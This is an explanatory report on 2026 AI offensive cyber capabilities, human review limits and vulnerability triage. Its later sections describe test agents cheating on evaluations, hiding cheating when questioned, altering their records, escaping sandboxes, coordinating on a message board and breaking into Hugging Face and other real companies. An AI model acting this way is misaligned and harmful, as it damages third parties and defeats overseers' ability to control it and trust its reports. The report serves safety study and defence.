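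Fitting an exponential curve to the best models' horizons gives a doubling time. If the horizon is *H* today and keeps doubling every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both curves by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

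Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in that study could do tasks of about three hours with 50% success. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 16 minutes, which is for an older model at 80% success. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months on general software tasks, using results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

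The direction of change looks secure, but the exact speed doesn't. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But speed is hard to measure at the top of the scale, where only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time with the limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. When a model solves every task, the test can't show how much further its ability extends. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

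The token limit in the time-horizon tests is also very low by the standards of the ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times that limit. So the horizons are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the longest attack an agent can carry out.

### Searching real products for unknown flaws

The company Irregular tests AI models for offensive skill using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests that the company ran with OpenAI's cooperation. The most realistic is FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges. An agent can succeed by finding a new vulnerability or by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

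| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

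The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" are Irregular's predictions, and they don't match the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Human experts may not be good at predicting which tasks are difficult for agents. That would also be a problem for any rule that let an agent do easy tasks alone but required a person for hard ones.

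GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that the older model had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database, and the agent's exploit for it worked on the latest release. Another was in the engine that runs websites' code in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw. On an up-to-date mobile device, the agent found a way to let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting all the flaws privately and describes them only in general terms.

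Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was also a hardened target, and GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run. The two findings are compatible because breaking one product with very strong protections is a different problem from getting through a company network, where the attacker can choose among many machines and services. Even a well-designed network of good products may leave an attacker a path between them.

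Evasion tasks, which test whether an agent can get past defences without detection, are the only part of Irregular's short tests where GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor. We have learned little about this skill from AISI's ranges, because nobody was watching for the agent. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an organisation with a good security team may be safer than the results from Zero Energy suggest. But one company's test of two models is weak evidence for that, and an agent that finishes in five hours may not need to avoid detection for long.

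### When the tested agent breaks the rules

A score shows skill only if the agent earned it in the intended way. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often agents tried to cheat on the institute's capture-the-flag tasks. The institute counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking the computer that runs the test instead of the target. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat, and the label doesn't imply that they meant to deceive anyone.

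The monitor, a second language model, read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions and marked both individual steps and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor probably still misses some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
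|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives GPT-5.4's total as 67 of 475 runs. With roughly that many runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more.

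These are attempts, so they don't mean that one result in ten is false. People at AISI read the records behind every capability result it publishes, and as far as it knows, none of those results came from cheating. AISI says other evaluators have had worse trouble, and that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attempts also reached beyond the test. In one, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

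When asked afterwards, the agents often failed to mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. Many didn't mention the shortcut before taking it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A security team should therefore not treat an agent's summary of its own work as proof that the agent stayed within its permissions.

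The study gives reason for caution about high scores on all the other tests in this field. As agents become more capable, testers have to read more records before they can trust a high score, and the shortcuts in those records may be more subtle. AISI says pressure to publish quickly could make it hard to check the records properly.

### How soon others can use the same skill

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how customers use their strongest models, block accounts and restrict a release. These controls don't work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and change. How long open-weight models take to catch up with the strongest models is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

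AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. On 70 of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

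The larger lag on the ranges is based on fewer tests, and AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, which shows how different the two measures can be. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the testing.

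The open models were also much cheaper. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Opus. The extra tokens won't make up for every weakness, but comparing models at equal token budgets makes the defender's position look better than comparing them at equal cost.

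GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so an open-weight model of similar skill would follow between January and April 2027 if the lag is four to seven months. AISI warns, however, that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later found that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, according to AISI's summary of their joint assessment.

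### What attackers have done so far

The best-known case of an agent being used in a real attack predates all these results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic closed their accounts once it noticed.

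Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. For example, they approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, and decided which stolen data to keep. The six cyber agencies recommend a similar arrangement to defenders. The agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, so nobody could have approved each action.

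The agent also sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it did not, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This account comes only from Anthropic, which knows what its model did but knows less about what happened inside the targets.

Since then, agents have found far more vulnerabilities. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. One would expect more attacks if attackers were finding vulnerabilities at the same pace or turning the new patches into exploits. There was still no comparable rise in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in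 the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using software that security professionals built for authorised testing. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

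The November statements are consistent if attackers are using AI to apply familiar methods more often, but the thousands of newly found flaws have not yet appeared in attacks. One possible reason is that attackers don't need a zero-day if a target hasn't installed last year's patches. Another may be that developers have given selected defenders early use of the strongest models, while the open models that the NCSC describes are months behind. But officials can count only the exploitation that somebody notices. An attacker who uses an unknown flaw carefully may stay hidden for months, so the lack of such attacks in autumn reports is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting the flaws agents found in the summer.

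The field data had not changed when AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, but the NCSC still told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. For most, the immediate danger is probably still the one the agency described in November. Every new patch adds to the work of the technicians who have to test and install it, and until they do, attackers can use cheap agents to try to exploit the known flaw it fixes.

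## Where does human review run out?

Suppose the security team in the thumbnail example required a person to approve every step its agent took. If the agent took 5,000 steps and the reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing one run on one library would take about 42 hours, or a full working week, and the agent would be waiting all that time.

Approving an agent's command takes seconds and mostly requires attention, but someone who knows the program would then have to check what the agent found. Maintainers can run out of time for this triage even if they never saw the agent at work.

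### Approving actions

Few teams require approval for every action, so 42 hours is a high estimate. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox and stops for permission only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, a run of 5,000 steps would produce 360 requests, or three hours of review. An agent that tests live systems would probably ask more often, because its targets are outside the sandbox.

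People may also decide in less than 30 seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per decision, and blocked 60% of the actions that went too far. Only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport.

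Those conditions were easy for a reviewer, because there were only 18 prompts and each described in plain language what the assistant was about to do. Developers usually see the command itself instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The study found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information.

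### Do people read the prompts?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

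Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a separate agent that examines each request, also approved about 99% of them. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

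At 30 seconds per prompt, the reviewer in the 42-hour example would get through 50 prompts in 25 minutes and reach the range where testers missed 19 out of 20 dangerous commands.

The real figure may be better than that. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if experienced staff did three times as well as the testers, they would miss more than half of those commands.

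Many users turn off the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about half of the tool's command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority at OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. A team may believe that a person approves each risky action when its settings already let most of them run automatically.

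*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work going. Some participants had also seen agents do more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. One participant refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the refusal.

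### Careful people approve carelessly too

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found little evidence that choosing more conscientious reviewers would reduce careless approvals. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the rest, 67% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

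Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt someone, also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

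The survey asked volunteers to describe their own habits, and they don't represent developers in general. It can't show cause, and developers who notice their lapses may be more willing to admit them. Still, the respondents who gave their agents the most freedom also tended to review the agents' requests least closely.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read passwords and other secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes a prompt that shows whether the user could undo the action. Claude Code's users already treat larger decisions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections will be about taste, but they show that people do stop and read when they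 have something to judge.

Putting more effort into review does not always expose defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which produce no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident whether they had found it or not, so asking them if they were sure would not have helped.

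### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

The best public record of checking vulnerability findings comes from Project Glasswing. Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and in May 2026 it reported how far the findings had progressed.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
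| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Anthropic said the search was on track to have surfaced "nearly 3,900" high or critical flaws. People had assessed 28% of the 6,202 candidates and confirmed 62.4% of those as high or critical. Applying that rate to all 6,202 gives about 3,870, which holds only if the other 72% would be confirmed at the same rate. If the reviewers began with the most convincing candidates, the true number is lower.

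Some of the 530 reported flaws were not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for an outside check. For those findings, Anthropic relied on the model's own rating. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported, and some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down.

If triage takes four hours per candidate, 23,019 candidates would take 92,076 hours, or about 46 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. At half an hour each, they would take less than six person-years, which a medium-sized security firm could supply. But the work falls unevenly. A hired analyst can reproduce a crash in any of a thousand projects, but each project often has only a handful of people who can tell whether the crash matters, and they also have to write or approve the patch.

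Anthropic said the number of patches in May was low because most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. Its disclosure dashboard has since made it possible to check the first reason. The May baseline for all severities comes from a message on Openwall's (2026) security mailing list.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
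|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 90-day window had closed by late August for all 1,596 reports made by May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch in November. The window can't explain that gap, though maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it and decided not to fix others.

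Over those 164 days Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day, sent 21 reports and learned of three patches. The November totals include other Claude models besides Mythos Preview, so some of the growth in candidates may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. Anthropic identifies human triage as the limiting step.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' check. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through them. Sending findings directly gets them to maintainers sooner, but it moves the triage from paid analysts to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

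The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, meaning only that the bug is real. That figure includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code.

### The model's severity ratings

A maintainer with more reports than time will start with the worst, so the order of review depends heavily on severity ratings. In September 2026, Garrity compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

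Maintainers must therefore have downgraded at least 40% of these flaws below the top two levels after looking at them. Marking nine out of ten reports as urgent barely helps maintainers decide what to do first.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data to help companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first and so benefits if buyers distrust the free ratings. His comparison also covers only the findings that maintainers had already rated, and maintainers have their own reasons to prefer a lower rating. But the outside firms' results from May support his comparison: they confirmed only 62.4% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. VulnCheck noted in an earlier analysis that Anthropic had acknowledged the overestimate.

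Garrity also doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This criticism is weaker, because maintainers who are months behind may have fixed few findings even if most are real, and Anthropic may withdraw a finding for reasons other than its being false. His criticism of the bookkeeping is stronger. Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger showed. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, as one would expect when findings wait for months in a queue.

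### What happened to curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and works on it full-time. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting real vulnerabilities. They reported 87 and were paid a little over $100,000 in total.

Then people began sending in reports that a language model had made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one that cited a nonexistent function, a debugging session that never took place and a crash that didn't happen. In his weekly letter of 20 December 2025, he counted twelve submissions in seven days, none of them confirmed, and wrote that it felt as if he had done nothing else all week. A week later there were nine more, one of which was real, and the longest ran to 736 lines.

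Curl closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. When the project resumed taking reports through the HackerOne platform in March, fabricated reports had almost disappeared. Ending the payments may have deterred people hoping for easy money, but AI models were also improving quickly, and nobody can separate the two effects.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before AI tools became common. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told him they were seeing the same thing. In May, curl was getting more than one report a day and had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). By 12 June it had eighteen.

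These better reports take longer to deal with. If a report cites a function that doesn't exist, a maintainer can often reject it after one search. An accurate report describes something the code really does, so the maintainer has to work out whether it is a security problem. That depends on who controls the input, what the documentation promises and how other programs use curl. For a confirmed vulnerability, someone also has to find out when the mistake entered the code, write the patch and the advisory, and agree on the details with the person who reported it. Stenberg puts the total at hours to days per report, although the fix is usually quick. Several people running the same tools also report the same flaw, so the team has to recognise duplicates.

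If 15% of reports are real and each takes four hours to assess, the team spends about 27 hours on triage for every vulnerability it confirms. In his talk, Stenberg quotes a similar calculation from Contrast Security, which also sells security tools. Scanning one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

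Most reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities now describe ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in June and produced 22 issues, one of which the maintainers were treating as a confirmed vulnerability. In November, Stenberg (2026) went through 45 findings from a scanner that Anthropic had built for open-source software. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were bugs with no effect on security, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. This means 80% of the scanner's findings were "just a bug", compared with about 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year. He thought the findings were of high quality but far too readily classified as vulnerabilities.

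In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from paying customers. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. People returned to work they had neglected since the spring, and no emergency came up. It was too early to say whether attackers had benefited.

The project can't ignore the queue for long, though. Until the autumn, Stenberg could say that every curl vulnerability of the last few years was low or medium severity. Then the team received a report serious enough that it brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Curl 8.23.0, which Stenberg scheduled for 14 October, was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only the third the project had rated high since 2021.

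### More than 100,000 entries

The public catalogue gained more than 100,000 CVEs from the start of 2026 to 13 November, or about 315 a day. That total is a poor measure of danger, since many entries concern software that a given organisation doesn't use, but somebody has to decide which ones apply. Companies have been hiring people to keep up with the patching, and they can't solve the problem by rushing, because a hurried patch can cause an outage.

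Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its kernel development, thinks the flood of reports has peaked. Stenberg expects the load to increase further before it eventually eases. Even if Torvalds is right about new reports, the pressure may not ease soon, because maintainers still have the old ones to fix. At the pace of patching between May and November, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports on Anthropic's dashboard, even if the company sent no more.

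## What happened when test agents acted outside their task in 2026?

Maintainers are falling behind even though most of the agents adding to their work stay on task. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had gone well beyond their tasks and acted against real companies and people, though nobody had asked them to. All three organisations were measuring hacking skill at the time, with cyber classifiers switched off.

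### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone, without internet access, though it could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should attack its practice target only through one named vulnerability and that any other route would count as a failure. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had no part in the test.

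The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note on the server in case some other agent had the file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used what they learned from the notes to get onto the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

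On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have found the alert less alarming because hacking was expected in the test.

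The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. This time the responders found that the agents had administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the stolen access and blocked the flaw. Their rebuild also accidentally erased the message board, but the response's leaders didn't know that the board existed or understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages and another to reach the internet.

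OpenAI had repaired the server but had not dealt with the behaviour that led agents to attack it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined those credentials with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several others.

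Hugging Face identified about 17,600 automated actions in its records, spread over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed about 147 hours to approve or refuse them all.

### Who noticed, and when

The attack happened on a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and this system flagged the intrusion by linking several signals. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

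Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. The attacking agents were running without safeguards, but when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

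OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken its data. By then OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its systems. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

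OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down a version from the same family that it had overlooked.

### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and examined records from about 1,300 agents. About 1,200 agents had used the message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The internal model ran about 95% of these agents. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it.

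The agents were trying to cheat on the ExploitGym test. Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They looked for ways to fool this check, and their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks days earlier.

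Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A few refused. One stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It had looked for permission before a harmful step, as a cautious agent should, but the other agent had no authority to give it.

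The agents also put a lot of effort into altering their own records, nearly always to fool the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A false entry still misleads anyone who relies on the records.

This investigation mainly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but can't rule out that it did.

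### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks.

Some of these tasks could not be solved as intended, because the named flaw gave an attacker no way to reach the answer. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its targets, or at least 269 tasks. If they are right, OpenAI's models had previously given correct answers to at least 71 such tasks, and must have used another flaw or cheated to do so. The test scores may therefore have contained a warning that nobody recognised.

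An impossible task doesn't always lead an agent to attack another company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly among them, several thousand had unsolved tasks, and most of those never joined the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join, perhaps because they had longer to look for a way around the problem.

An agent searching real software will often be in a similar position. Suppose the security team asks its agent to build an exploit for the crash in the thumbnail library, but no exploit is possible. The agent should report that it failed. But if its training rewarded only success, it may start looking beyond the library.

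### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching records of old tests, and it later found a fourth. All four took place in capture-the-flag tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

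In the earliest incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this in August and has not yet studied it as closely as the other three incidents.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model attacked the same company in four runs.

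An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly decided that it was seeing a complete replica and broke into accounts unrelated to the test. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped at once.

Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The model published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

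### Would better information have stopped them?

Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. For that model, a clear statement of which systems it was allowed to access might have prevented much of the harm.

Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when it saw stronger hints that the target was real, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs.

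These experiments changed Anthropic's view of what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It now thinks that what a model says it believes is too little evidence for that conclusion. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the work that had led up to it, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concludes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about possible harm.

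That interpretation fits the experiments, but it doesn't establish what Mythos 5 "knew" when it entered the security company's database. A long record with many references to a simulation could mislead a model even if it had no tendency to favour convenient conclusions. Anthropic examined activity inside the model and found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

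Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with a capture-the-flag task that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The improvement is large, but the 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation it has correctly identified might be careful on a real network, but it might also mistake a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

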